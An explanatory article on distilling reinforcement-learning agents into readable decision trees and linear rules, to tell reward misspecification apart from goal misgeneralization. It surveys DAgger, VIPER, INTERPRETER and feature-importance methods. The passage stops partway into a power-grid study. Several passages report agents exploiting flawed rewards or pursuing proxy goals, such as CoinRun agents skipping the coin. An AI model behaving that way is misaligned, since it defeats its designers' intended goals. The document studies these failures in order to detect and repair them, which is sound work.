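# Using readable surrogates of learned agents to diagnose and repair reward functions

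## Reward functions, learned agents and readable surrogates

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program receives a number after each action and, over many repetitions, shifts towards the behaviour that produces the largest total. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play video games and steer simulated robots. A designer writes the rule that produces the numbers, but a program can get a high total while doing something the designer didn't intend. The finished program is usually a neural network, a large collection of numerical weights, and nobody can see from the weights why it acts as it does.

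A readable surrogate lets people study a trained network without interpreting its weights. Someone records what the network does in many situations, then fits a small model to those records, usually a short set of if-then rules that match the network's choices as often as possible. A person reading the rules may be able to tell what the network is pursuing. If that is the wrong goal, the designer can rewrite the reward function. Whether this works depends on several steps that are easy to confuse, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

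### The can-collecting robot

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The robot's decision-making program is the *agent*. At each step it receives a description of the current situation, called the *state*, and picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to base and recharge. In the chapter, the state is only whether the charge is high or low. A richer state might include the exact charge, the distance to the nearest can and the time of day. Each such named quantity is a *feature*. The agent's *policy* maps every state it could encounter to an action.

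The *reward function* assigns a number to each step. Here it gives +1 for every can collected, −3 whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, and 0 otherwise. The chapter treats the reward function as external to the agent, even if the hardware that computes it is inside the robot, because the function defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

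Training aims at more than the next reward. Its target is the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a robot that finds nothing, then a can, then nothing, then another can has a return of 0.9 + 0.729, or about 1.63. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that only the immediate reward matters at γ = 0, and that the agent gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1.

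The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. For illustration, suppose a successful search brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one. A search that starts on high charge always succeeds but has a 50% chance of leaving the charge low. A search that starts on low charge has a 50% chance of flattening the battery. If that happens, the robot collects nothing, receives the −3 reward and is rescued and fully recharged. With γ still at 0.9 and the policy "search when high, recharge when low", the Q-values on low charge are about 12.4 for recharging, 12.2 for waiting and 11.3 for searching.

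The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the expected return from following the policy, so on low charge searching has an advantage of −1.1, waiting −0.2 and recharging zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this to how much a chess move gains over the player's usual play. No action has a positive advantage in either state, so the policy is *optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return.

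If γ is now set to 0, a robot low on charge compares one can for waiting with nothing for recharging, so it waits and never goes home. The reward function is unchanged. Behaviour therefore depends on more than the reward function, which matters when inferring the reward function from behaviour.

### Rules a person can follow

A decision tree is a policy (or any other model) in the form of nested tests. With a richer state, the robot's might be three lines long:

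```
if battery < 20%: recharge
else if nearest_can < 3 metres: search
else: wait
```

Each test is called a *split* because it divides the states into those that pass and those that fail. The number in the test, 20% or 3 metres, is its *threshold*. Each line ends in a *leaf*, the action the tree returns. A reader can find the action for 50% charge and a can two metres away by starting at the top, applying the tests in order and stopping at the first leaf reached.

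Trees for real agents look similar but are longer. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on Atari games and turned them into trees. In one state of the game Skiing, the tree outputs "steer right" because the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is above 15 pixels. A reader can see that this is a sensible reason without knowing anything about neural networks.

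A *surrogate* is a readable model fitted to imitate an agent, and the fitting is called *distillation*. When the agent is a neural network, the surrogate is a means of inspecting that network, so any rule in the surrogate that the network does not follow is an error. When the agent is itself a decision tree, its rules are the policy and cannot misrepresent it. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) found that an earlier method for training trees directly by trial and error failed even on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They instead trained a network first and then copied it into a tree.

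In an intermediate case, Delfosse and colleagues train a network, distil it into a tree, and then have the tree play in the network's place. The tree's rules describe the agent that plays exactly, but they describe the network, which is what training shaped, only as well as the tree copies it.

### Three gaps

The designer writes a reward function meant to express an intended goal, training produces an agent from that reward function, and a surrogate approximates the agent with rules that people can read. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

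*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the intended goal and the reward function, so that maximising the reward leads to behaviour the designer did not intend. If the robot earns +1 each time a can drops into its bin, it will earn more by tipping out the bin and collecting the same cans again than by collecting each can once. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has a similar warning about chess, where an agent rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them but lose the game.

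*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines misspecification formally. A person has expectations about which states the agent should reach or avoid, and how often. A reward function that looks sufficient to that person is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the actual environment breaks at least one of those expectations. This definition does not depend on what any particular agent has learned, so a badly trained robot that never discovers the trick with the bin still has a misspecified reward function.

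Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate how this happens with an example of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who mixes up the switches writes a reward function that is correct given her beliefs but sends the agent to the unsafe state. No reward function that she would accept as correct would get the agent to safety, so her understanding of the environment has to be repaired instead. They add that the designer may also wrongly predict which policy the agent will settle on, or overlook some path by which a policy breaks an expectation.

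In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward function is correct, but the agent learns to pursue something that matched the goal in training and departs from it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard demonstration, using CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still ran skilfully past the enemies and obstacles to the right-hand end, and often skipped the coin. They had learned to go right because, in training, this earned the same reward as going to the coin.

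Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and was shown the way by an expert partner during training. When the partner instead took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected negative reward, although its past reward was among its inputs. The same agent got stuck near the top of the map when the researchers flipped its view upside down. This second failure is one of incompetence, which often loses less reward, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random in this task usually scores 0 or 1. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that measures which improve an agent's general competence can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent then plans better towards the wrong goal.

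These two failures are not always easy to tell apart. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. That is an error only if the designer meant "line" and not "yellow". Nothing in training had settled which was meant. To call a behavior goal misgeneralization, one has to know how the reward function would score situations that never occurred in training.

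The last gap is between the agent and its surrogate. A tree may be too small, or lack the right features, to reproduce what the network does. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found no tree of up to 64 nodes that matched the original agent's score on the Atari game Tennis or on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. Someone reading one of those trees would be studying a weaker policy with different rules, though they could tell from its low score that it didn't match the agent.

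### Why the diagnosis matters

Reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization need different repairs. For a misspecified reward, the designer changes the reward function and trains again. This may not fix goal misgeneralization. If the reward for the CoinRun coin were raised from 10 to 20, an agent that goes right would still earn as much as one that goes for the coin. Changing the levels helped more. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went after it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues also found that a change to the training conditions helped. Their agent picked up shields against monsters and kept doing so once the monsters were gone. It had trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, but an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have the problem.

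More varied training does not fix a misspecified reward, and it may produce an agent that exploits the reward in more places. Delfosse and colleagues used separate repairs for faults in what the agent had learned and faults in the reward. They hid the opponent's paddle from a Pong agent that had learned to track it instead of the ball, and they added a reward term in a game whose scoring was at fault.

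The remedy for an unfaithful surrogate is a better surrogate, perhaps a larger tree or one that splits on other features. Otherwise, someone might find an alarming rule in the tree, rewrite a sound reward function because of it, and retrain an agent that never followed the rule.

### Where the idea came from

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller by training a compact "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) applied this to reinforcement learning. Across ten Atari games, their students performed about as well as the teachers with a fifteenth of the parameters, but they were still neural networks and no easier to read. Bastani and colleagues used a decision tree as the student, mainly because it is far easier to prove things about a tree. In a toy version of Pong, they found a starting position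 from which the tree lost, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed this. Their trees could have hundreds of nodes. Kohler and colleagues object that a person cannot work through such trees, and they limit the size of their own.

Another field, explainable reinforcement learning, worked on making agents legible. It commonly uses importance maps, which highlight the parts of the input that affect a decision. Kohler and colleagues argue that these maps don't show how the decision uses those parts, which makes faults hard to find or correct. Meanwhile, research on misspecified rewards had identified the faults to look for.

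### The hope, and what it takes for granted

The hope is to distil the agent into rules, use the rules to identify what it pursues, compare that with the intended goal, and correct the reward function where the two differ. Two questions must be resolved first.

A surrogate can make the same choices as an agent for different reasons. Distillation compares only the choices, and the usual check is *action fidelity*, the share of states in which surrogate and agent choose the same action. Suppose that most of the office's empty cans lie near the vending machine. A tree that splits on the distance to the machine could agree with the network in almost every state, even though the network responds to the cans.

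The features that drive an agent's behaviour can differ from those that earn reward. The first split in the robot's tree is on battery charge, but the reward function includes only cans and rescues. Charge is an *instrumental feature*, which the agent uses because it helps to obtain reward. Someone who read the splits as a list of what earns reward would wrongly include charge. In CoinRun, the same reading would lead them to overlook the coin, which earns all the reward but barely affects where the agent goes. A more general obstacle to inferring reward from behaviour is partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well.

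In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key in sight helped the agent earn reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing. A surrogate might well have contained the rule "if a key is in view, fetch it" in both settings, and the wording alone would not show that the rule served the reward in training but was a fault in the test.

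## How an agent is distilled into rules

The simplest way to distil an agent is to fit a tree to a record of its choices, which is called *behavioural cloning*. Most of the work described below fits the tree with CART, an algorithm from the 1980s that builds a tree from the top down. CART tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that makes the actions within each of the two groups most uniform. It then repeats this within each group until the actions there are all the same or the tree reaches a size limit.

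The Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group's records that show action k. If the can-collecting robot searched in half of the records and waited in the other half, the index is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. With 90% searches it is 0.18, and with only searches it is 0. CART picks the best split at each point without looking ahead, so it can miss a smaller tree that starts with a split that scores worse.

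### Why plain copying fails

The records cover only states that the agent itself reached. Suppose the robot's network always sends it home at 20% charge. No record then shows what to do at 5% charge and thirty metres from base. If the tree mistakenly keeps the robot out too long, the robot ends up in that situation. The tree's rules there are guesswork, so a second mistake is more likely than the first was.

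*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much a copy's mistakes can compound. Suppose the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the agent visits, and the task lasts T steps. An early mistake can cause mistakes at every later step, so the expected number can be as high as T²ε, compared with Tε if mistakes stayed isolated. With ε at 0.1% and T at 100, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. A copy can therefore have an action fidelity of 99.9% on the agent's own states and still do badly at the task.

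Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Let the agent run, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree run, and record the states it reaches, including those its own mistakes lead to.
3. Query the agent for the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier records and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the tree that does best in a final check.

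When the first tree controls the robot, the robot wanders off and runs low on charge. The network then supplies the right action for 5% charge at thirty metres, and the next tree learns from that example.

Ross and colleagues prove that with DAgger the extra loss grows roughly as uTε, not T²ε, where ε is the error rate on the states that the successive copies reached and u is the most extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the agent takes over straight afterwards. If the agent can recover within a few steps, u is small, but if a single wrong action ends the run, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than T²ε. Bastani and colleagues point out that the proof also requires a kind of smoothness in the fitting problem that decision trees lack. DAgger is therefore a sensible procedure for trees, but it has no formal guarantee.

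In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled existing networks into roughly 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear models and small networks. Policies distilled with DAgger scored higher than those distilled with behavioural cloning on both classic control tasks and simulated robots.

### Counting a mistake by what it costs

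DAgger treats every disagreement with the agent as equally bad. VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, runs the same loop but gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from state s, and minₐ Q(s, a) is the Q-value of the worst action available there. In a harmless state with two actions whose Q-values are 10 and 9.8, the agent picks the better one, so V is 10 and the weight is 0.2. In a dangerous state where the Q-values are 10 and −50, the weight is 60. VIPER then draws a new training set from the records with probabilities proportional to the weights, so a record of the dangerous state is 300 times as likely to be drawn as a record of the harmless one. CART fits the tree to this new set as usual.

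The formula measures only the loss from choosing the worst action. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −50, the weight is 60, even though a tree that confuses the two good actions loses only 0.1.

Bastani and colleagues use an artificial corridor to show why weighting could matter. The agent starts in the middle. The largest reward lies below a spot near the left end, and the right end has a slightly smaller reward. The agent walks left and goes down at the correct spot. Suppose the only copies available are "always go left" and "always go right". The copy that goes left matches the agent everywhere except at that one spot, so it walks past the reward and gets nothing. The copy that goes right differs from the agent almost everywhere but gets nearly the full reward. The weighted measure ranks "always go right" higher, even though "always go left" has higher plain action fidelity.

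The high-return copy is also a bad one for diagnosing the agent, however, because its rule suggests that the agent is heading for the right-hand end. Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that perform well and are easy to verify, and return matters most for that purpose.

On Atari Pong, VIPER needed a decision tree with 769 nodes to reach a perfect score of 21, while unweighted DAgger needed one with 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, don't achieve the best possible tradeoff between size and performance. VIPER still became popular, and *MAVIPER* (2022) built on it to produce tree policies for tasks with several agents.

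Later tests have mostly failed to reproduce the advantage of weighting. Kohler and colleagues tried both versions of the loop when they built INTERPRETER, a distillation method for producing short programs. For a given number of nodes, the weighted and unweighted trees scored about the same, including on the original Atari Pong. They suggest that the cause may be poor Q-value estimates from their agents, their different kind of split, or their limit on leaves instead of depth. They also define the weight differently, using the average Q-value in place of V(s). With two actions, this halves every weight, which leaves the proportions unchanged and has no effect. With three actions, the proportions can change. For example, Q-values of 10, 10 and −50 give a weight of 40, and 10, −50 and −50 give 20, while VIPER's formula gives 60 for both. It is unclear whether this difference affected the result.

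*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) also found little difference. Its trees of depth 8 scored 480 out of 500 on cart-pole with the weighting and 476 without it. On LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the weighted trees did slightly worse. The exception is the 2025 comparison by Kohler and colleagues, where the weighted version did best on Atari games, but only about 400 of the 40,000 policies came from those games. Although there is a good argument for the weighting, there is not much evidence that it improves trees small enough to read.

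### INTERPRETER: trees as short programs

INTERPRETER runs the DAgger loop for ten rounds of 10,000 steps, using VIPER's weighting when Q-values are available. It is distinctive in how it prepares the features, limits the tree and presents the result.

Distillation begins by masking features that never change. In Pong, each paddle moves only up and down, so its horizontal position is constant and a decision tree doesn't need it. In the submarine game Seaquest, masking cuts the number of features from 172 to 54.

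INTERPRETER then adds the difference between every pair of remaining features as a feature in its own right. A Pong player mostly needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle, and one test settles that:

```
if ball_height - paddle_height > 0: up
else: down
```

A tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate this rule with a staircase of tests, such as "ball above 50 and paddle below 50" followed by "ball above 60 and paddle below 60". A split that tests a combination of features is called *oblique*.

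Pairs multiply quickly, which is why the masking comes first. With 172 features there are 14,706 differences, and with 54 there are 1,431.

The designer also sets a maximum number of leaves. A tree with K leaves has 2K − 1 nodes in total, so a tree with 32 leaves has 63 nodes. After the last round, INTERPRETER selects the tree that scores best in the environment, rewrites it as nested if-else statements in Python and merges redundant branches. A programmer can then edit the code and run it.

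Kohler and colleagues removed these components in turn to see which ones mattered. On Atari, no tree came close to the agent's score without oblique splits, even with many nodes. Masking also produced a large gain, partly because fitting without it ran out of memory on the games with the most features, and Kohler and colleagues counted those failures as random play. With all the components, programs of 64 nodes matched or beat the agent on six of eight Atari games, and extraction took a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

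A distillation method can only use the features it is given. If nobody encodes Seaquest's oxygen gauge, no rule can include oxygen. This matters most when the agent and the tree receive different inputs. The Pong network that Bastani and colleagues copied took the screen image as input, but their tree received only a handful of numbers for the ball and paddle. The tree had to use those numbers to express anything the network picked up elsewhere on the screen.

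### Linear surrogates

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) uses a linear model instead of a tree. The model computes a weighted sum of the features for each action, and the action with the highest sum is the most likely choice. A reader can see from the weights which features favour which action.

Their method works from a fixed set of recorded runs with the agent's Q-values attached, so nobody has to query the agent again. Training adjusts the weights to increase

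(expected advantage of the model's actions) − η × (squared gap between the model's and the agent's action probabilities)

The advantage term uses the agent's estimates of how much worse each action is than its usual behavior. It therefore distinguishes a slightly inferior action from a disastrous one, which VIPER's weight does not. The gap term keeps the model close to the agent; without it, training would optimize for the best linear policy, whether or not it resembled the agent. The number η sets the relative weight of the two terms.

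Both terms come from a theorem that limits how far the model's return can fall below the agent's. The theorem multiplies the gap term by γ/(2(1 − γ)³), which is 450 at γ = 0.9, but the control experiments set this factor, η, by hand to values such as 0.01. So although the theorem explains the form of the method, it guarantees little about the models the method produced.

Dispoto and colleagues compared their method only with behavioural cloning, not with DAgger or VIPER. In a pole-balancing task with 100 possible forces, the advantage term gave higher and steadier scores than cloning alone. In a task where a car has to build up momentum to leave a valley, cloning alone was enough, because small errors do little harm.

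Dispoto and colleagues also used a linear model to copy an agent that traded a financial instrument. The model in effect bought when the volume of the best buy offers exceeded that of the best sell offers, and sold in the opposite case. They take this rule to be what the agent had learned. But the agent was a collection of boosted trees, and its own importance scores were high for most of its many features. A similar profit doesn't show whether the rule is the agent's real strategy or only the closest approximation a linear model can express.

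Linear models are also limited because they give a feature the same weight in every state. A linear copy of the robot cannot contain the rule that the charge must be above 20% for the distance to the nearest can to matter.

### What the copy loses

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a manuscript still under revision, Ringer and Tokic (2026) used INTERPRETER's approach to distill a set of published agents into trees of up to 1,024 leaves each. The table gives the average total reward per episode, where higher is better.

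| Task | Agent | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot (swinging a two-part arm) | −84 | −86 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |

Distillation preserves almost all of the agent's reward on the simple tasks but loses about half of it on the two legged robots, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Ringer and Tokic think 1,024 leaves were probably too few for these robots. That fits the result on Walker2d, where Kohler and colleagues also failed to match the agent. The HalfCheetah result is harder to explain, because Kohler and colleagues report matching the agent there with far smaller trees, and Bastani and colleagues came within 5% of theirs using 9,757 nodes. The three groups copied different agents or used different versions of the task, so the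 size of the loss doesn't depend only on the robot.

Marton and colleagues argue more generally that converting a network into a tree after training loses information. They measure the loss as Cohen's D, the drop in average reward divided by the spread of the results, and count anything above 0.8 as large. Over five control tasks, the loss averaged 3.4 for trees of depth 5 and 2.5 for trees of depth 8. Most of it came from two tasks. At depth 8, the reward fell from −169 to −854 on Pendulum and from 256 to −150 on LunarLander, but only from −71 to −75 on Acrobot. Ringer and Tokic lost little reward on Pendulum and none on LunarLander. A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves, and Marton and colleagues split on single features, so much of their loss may come from the kind of tree they used rather than from distillation itself.

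In all these results, "loss" means lost reward, which only indirectly indicates whether the tree describes the agent. On LunarLander, Ringer and Tokic's tree beats its agent by 84 points. They suspect that the agent was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalises better. The higher score is welcome to a user who wants a good lander, but it also means the tree behaves differently from the agent, which is a concern for anyone using the tree to inspect the agent.

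A network and a tree can earn equal scores and still behave differently. In Bastani and colleagues' toy version of Pong, a network and a 31-node tree both reached the maximum reward in 50 test games. They later found a starting state from which the tree loses but the network does not.

Action fidelity is a more direct check, but measuring it only on states the agent visits reveals little about how a tree acts in the states it reaches after a mistake. An average over all states can also hide disagreement in the few that matter. Even perfect agreement doesn't establish that the tree and the agent choose actions for the same reasons. Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after seeding. The resulting program matched the expert's amount every time. Yet each of its tests subtracts another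 quantity from the nitrogen level, while the expert's rule, as they describe it, is based on the number of days since seeding. An agronomist judged the program's features sensible, but a reader would not guess the expert's rule from them.

### Training the tree itself

Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion by training a tree from the start. This is difficult because neural-network training relies on gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each number would affect the result, to decide how to adjust the numbers. A hard test provides no useful gradient, because moving its threshold from 20% to 20.1% usually changes no action and occasionally replaces one action with another.

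The SYMPOL method stores a score and a threshold for every feature at every split. When the tree acts, each split uses only its highest-scoring feature and returns yes or no. When the training algorithm calculates an update, it treats this abrupt yes-or-no step as a smooth curve to calculate which way to move the scores and thresholds. The tree that acts is therefore an ordinary decision tree throughout training. A neural network estimates future rewards but never chooses an action.

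Changing a split near the top of the tree redirects many states at once, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL counters this by collecting more experience before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount.

On the control tasks, the finished trees averaged about 50 nodes after redundant branches were removed. They reached the full score of 500 on cart-pole. On Pendulum they scored −323, far better than the distilled tree's −854 but behind the network's −191. On LunarLander they scored −57 against the network's 241, so a small tree can still perform worse than a network when it is trained directly. With direct training, though, the tree the reader sees is the policy that got these scores.

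*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes a similar criticism, that distilling an agent produces a poor tree if no tree can approximate the agent well, and proposes another way to train tree policies. According to Marton and colleagues, this method makes the learning problem harder and has worked only on very simple tasks.

A tree trained directly is a new agent. If a company has a network that behaves oddly, SYMPOL can train a tree on the same reward function, but the tree may learn different behaviour, without the network's fault or with one of its own. The tree can still help expose a misspecified reward, since any capable agent may exploit such a reward, but it cannot show whether the existing network has misgeneralised. That requires studying the network itself, and distillation remains one of the few ways to do so in readable rules.

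### How small is readable?

In Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiments, each additional point took more nodes as the trees improved. VIPER needed 31 nodes to tie with the opponent, 127 to reach a score of 20, and 769 to reach 21, an increase of 642 nodes for the last point.

A designer can also grow a large tree and cut it back. The most successful method that Ringer and Tokic tried counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones, and runs the policy again. It keeps the cut only if the reward stays above a set floor. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the tree scored 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 and 206 with 32, though scores varied so much between episodes that the low score at 116 leaves may be partly chance. This method carries a risk for diagnosis because branches that handle rare situations are among the first removed, and an agent's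 odd behaviour may occur only in those situations.

Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves in the tree. They concede that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to follow than a smaller one with obscure features, and they did not test this on people.

In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues distinguish between working out the action for a single state and reading the whole policy. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, finding one action takes 10 tests, while reading the whole policy means going through all 1,023. They use the time a computer needs to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of the first task, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the second.

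These measurements depend heavily on how the program is written. In the INTERPRETER experiments, the same trees, with 64 tests, took 79 microseconds per action as plain Python and 236 in a standard library's format. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step Python before measuring it. Their measures then lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than linear formulas or networks. No kind of policy gave the best balance of readability and reward on every task.

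Computer time and file size are easy to measure, but they don't reflect what the features mean. The condition `nitrogen - biomass < -930.64` is as short and as fast to evaluate as `battery < 20`. Only people can judge which is easier to understand, and direct evidence from people is scarce. For INTERPRETER, that evidence consists of ratings by a small group of machine-learning practitioners.

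## Whether the surrogate relies on the same features as the agent

A surrogate used for diagnosis should make the same choices as the agent and rely on the same features. Its *feature fidelity* is the degree to which it relies on the same features.

### Reading features out of a tree

The simplest method is to follow the tree's path for one state. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from LunarLander in which the lander's vertical velocity is −0.58 (falling) and its angular velocity is −0.05. The tree tests whether vertical velocity is at most −0.05, angular velocity is at most 0.02, and vertical velocity is at most −0.1. All three hold, so the tree's output is to fire the main engine. The third test makes the first redundant, so the rule for this path is that the lander is falling at 0.1 or faster and its angular velocity is at most 0.02.

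A path covers one decision, and it doesn't show which tests mattered, since the branch not taken might end in the same action. Understanding a path also requires knowing what its features mean. In Ms. Pac-Man, where a neural network compresses the screen into 16 unnamed numbers, the example path is "feature 13 above 0.81, feature 7 at most 1.97, feature 11 at most 20.08: action 7". The rule is easy to follow, but readers can't tell what those features represent in the game.

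A reader can count how many splits in the whole tree use each feature, but this gives the first split, which every state passes through, the same weight as one near the bottom that affects a handful of states. *Impurity-based importance* corrects for this by scoring each split as the drop in the Gini index it causes, multiplied by the share of records that reach it. A feature's importance is the total score of its splits. If 20% of the robot's records are "recharge" and the rest are "search", the index starts at 0.32. A first split that separates the two perfectly scores the full 0.32. A lower split that perfectly separates the same mixture, but that only a tenth of the records reach, scores 0.032.

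*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that these scores can favour features with many possible thresholds. A tree can split a battery reading at dozens of points but an on-off switch at only one, so the battery reading is more likely to look useful by chance. All three methods also describe only the tree.

### Two features that almost always agree

Suppose the can-collecting robot has a warning light that should come on when the charge falls below 20%, and the state description includes both the light and the charge. Of 10,000 recorded states, the charge is low in 2,000 and the light is on in 2,000. Because of a slight fault, the light is off in five states where the charge is low and on in five where the charge is fine, so the two features agree in 99.9% of states. The agent recharges when the light is on, searches when it is off, and ignores the charge.

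A tree that splits on the light matches the agent in every state, and a tree that splits on the charge matches it in 99.9% of them. Given all 10,000 records, CART would pick the light, but only narrowly, because the Gini index drops by 0.320 for the light and 0.318 for the charge. A random sample of 500 states has about a 61% chance of containing none in which the two features differ, in which case they score the same and the choice between them is arbitrary. If the tree splits on the charge, its action fidelity on that sample is still 100%, but its importance scores assign all the importance to the charge and none to the light, the reverse of how the agent uses them.

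Only states in which the features differ can show which one the agent uses, so adding more of the usual states doesn't help. In those ten states, the light tree matches the agent every time and the charge tree never does, but averaged over 10,000 states, the difference in their agreement with the agent is only a tenth of a percentage point. The difference matters a lot if the bulb burns out, because the agent will then run its battery flat, while anyone who has read the charge tree will expect it to go home. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the right-hand end of the level coincided in a similar way.

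### Shuffling a feature's values

*Permutation importance* works on any model, so it can compare a network with its tree. The method shuffles one feature's values among the recorded states, leaves the other features alone, and measures the damage:

importance of feature j = (average error with j shuffled) − (average error without shuffling)

For a policy, an "error" can be any action that differs from the policy's original choice, so a feature's importance is the share of states in which shuffling that feature changes the action. Shuffling the light changes about 32% of the robot agent's actions, and shuffling the charge changes none. The figures are reversed for the charge tree, so the comparison shows that the tree and the agent rely on different features, which action fidelity missed.

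A real network may be less clear-cut. It might recharge if the light is on *or* the charge is low, which is nearly the same policy in training. Shuffling either feature then changes about 16% of its actions, almost all in combinations of light and charge that the robot rarely encounters. Hooker and Mentch identify this as the general problem with shuffling correlated features. In a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, shuffling would test the response to pregnant men as often as to pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the score depends on how the model extrapolates.

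They measured the effect on simulated data from a known formula in which five of the ten features mattered equally. When two of those five were strongly correlated, neural networks and random forests (which combine many trees) ranked the pair above the other three. These models also often ranked the pair above a feature that had a larger effect. Linear models kept the correct order.

One remedy is to shuffle only within plausible limits. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predict each feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. They first map each feature onto a bell curve, which keeps the new values within the observed range. But the result measures only what a feature contributes beyond the others. Shuffling the robot's light only among states with the same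 charge status changes about 0.2% of the agent's actions, so a reader might dismiss the light as irrelevant even though every decision depends on it.

SHAP, another common method, divides the credit for an output among the features. It averages what each feature adds over every order in which the features could become known. In the version that Qian and colleagues adopt, unknown features take values that usually accompany the known ones. Suppose the charge is low and the light is on. An observer who knew neither fact would give the agent a 20% chance of recharging. The agent does recharge, so there is 0.8 of credit to divide. The light gets 0.401 and the charge gets 0.399, even though the agent ignores the charge, because the light is almost always on when the charge is low. Drawing the unknown values independently would give the light the full 0.8, but it would also bring back the implausible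 combinations that Borgonovo and colleagues object to in SHAP as people usually compute it.

They also note that one feature can have different importance in models that predict equally well. A feature's importance can therefore differ between an agent and a surrogate with high action fidelity.

### Rules that come from the fitting

Ties between actions also create differences between the surrogate and the agent. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, trained an agent to reach the top right corner of a 20-by-20 grid while avoiding mud near the centre. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. When each record listed one of the two at random, the rule-learning algorithm divided the grid into a patchwork of sectors. When the records listed both, it found two rules: go right until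 the last column, then go up.

Both sets of rules describe the same agent. The preference for going right first comes from the algorithm, and the two short rules leave out the mud, which the agent walks around. Coppens and colleagues recovered the detour by fitting a second time wherever the rules and the agent differed.

They also distilled an agent that played a Mario game and received a description of the 100 squares around Mario. They tried fitting rules to all 100 squares, but the ten rules they list use only the quarter ahead of and above him, because those rules were easier to read. The rules refer to bricks, red coins and empty spaces. They can't refer to anything behind Mario, so they aren't evidence that the agent ignores what is there.

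### The power-grid study

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) directly compared feature importance in an agent and its surrogate and found that it differed. The agent managed a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 transmission lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. When a line carries too much power, it may disconnect and overload others. The agent could relieve a line by choosing from 219 actions that changed which busbar (a shared connection point inside a substation) the equipment was on.

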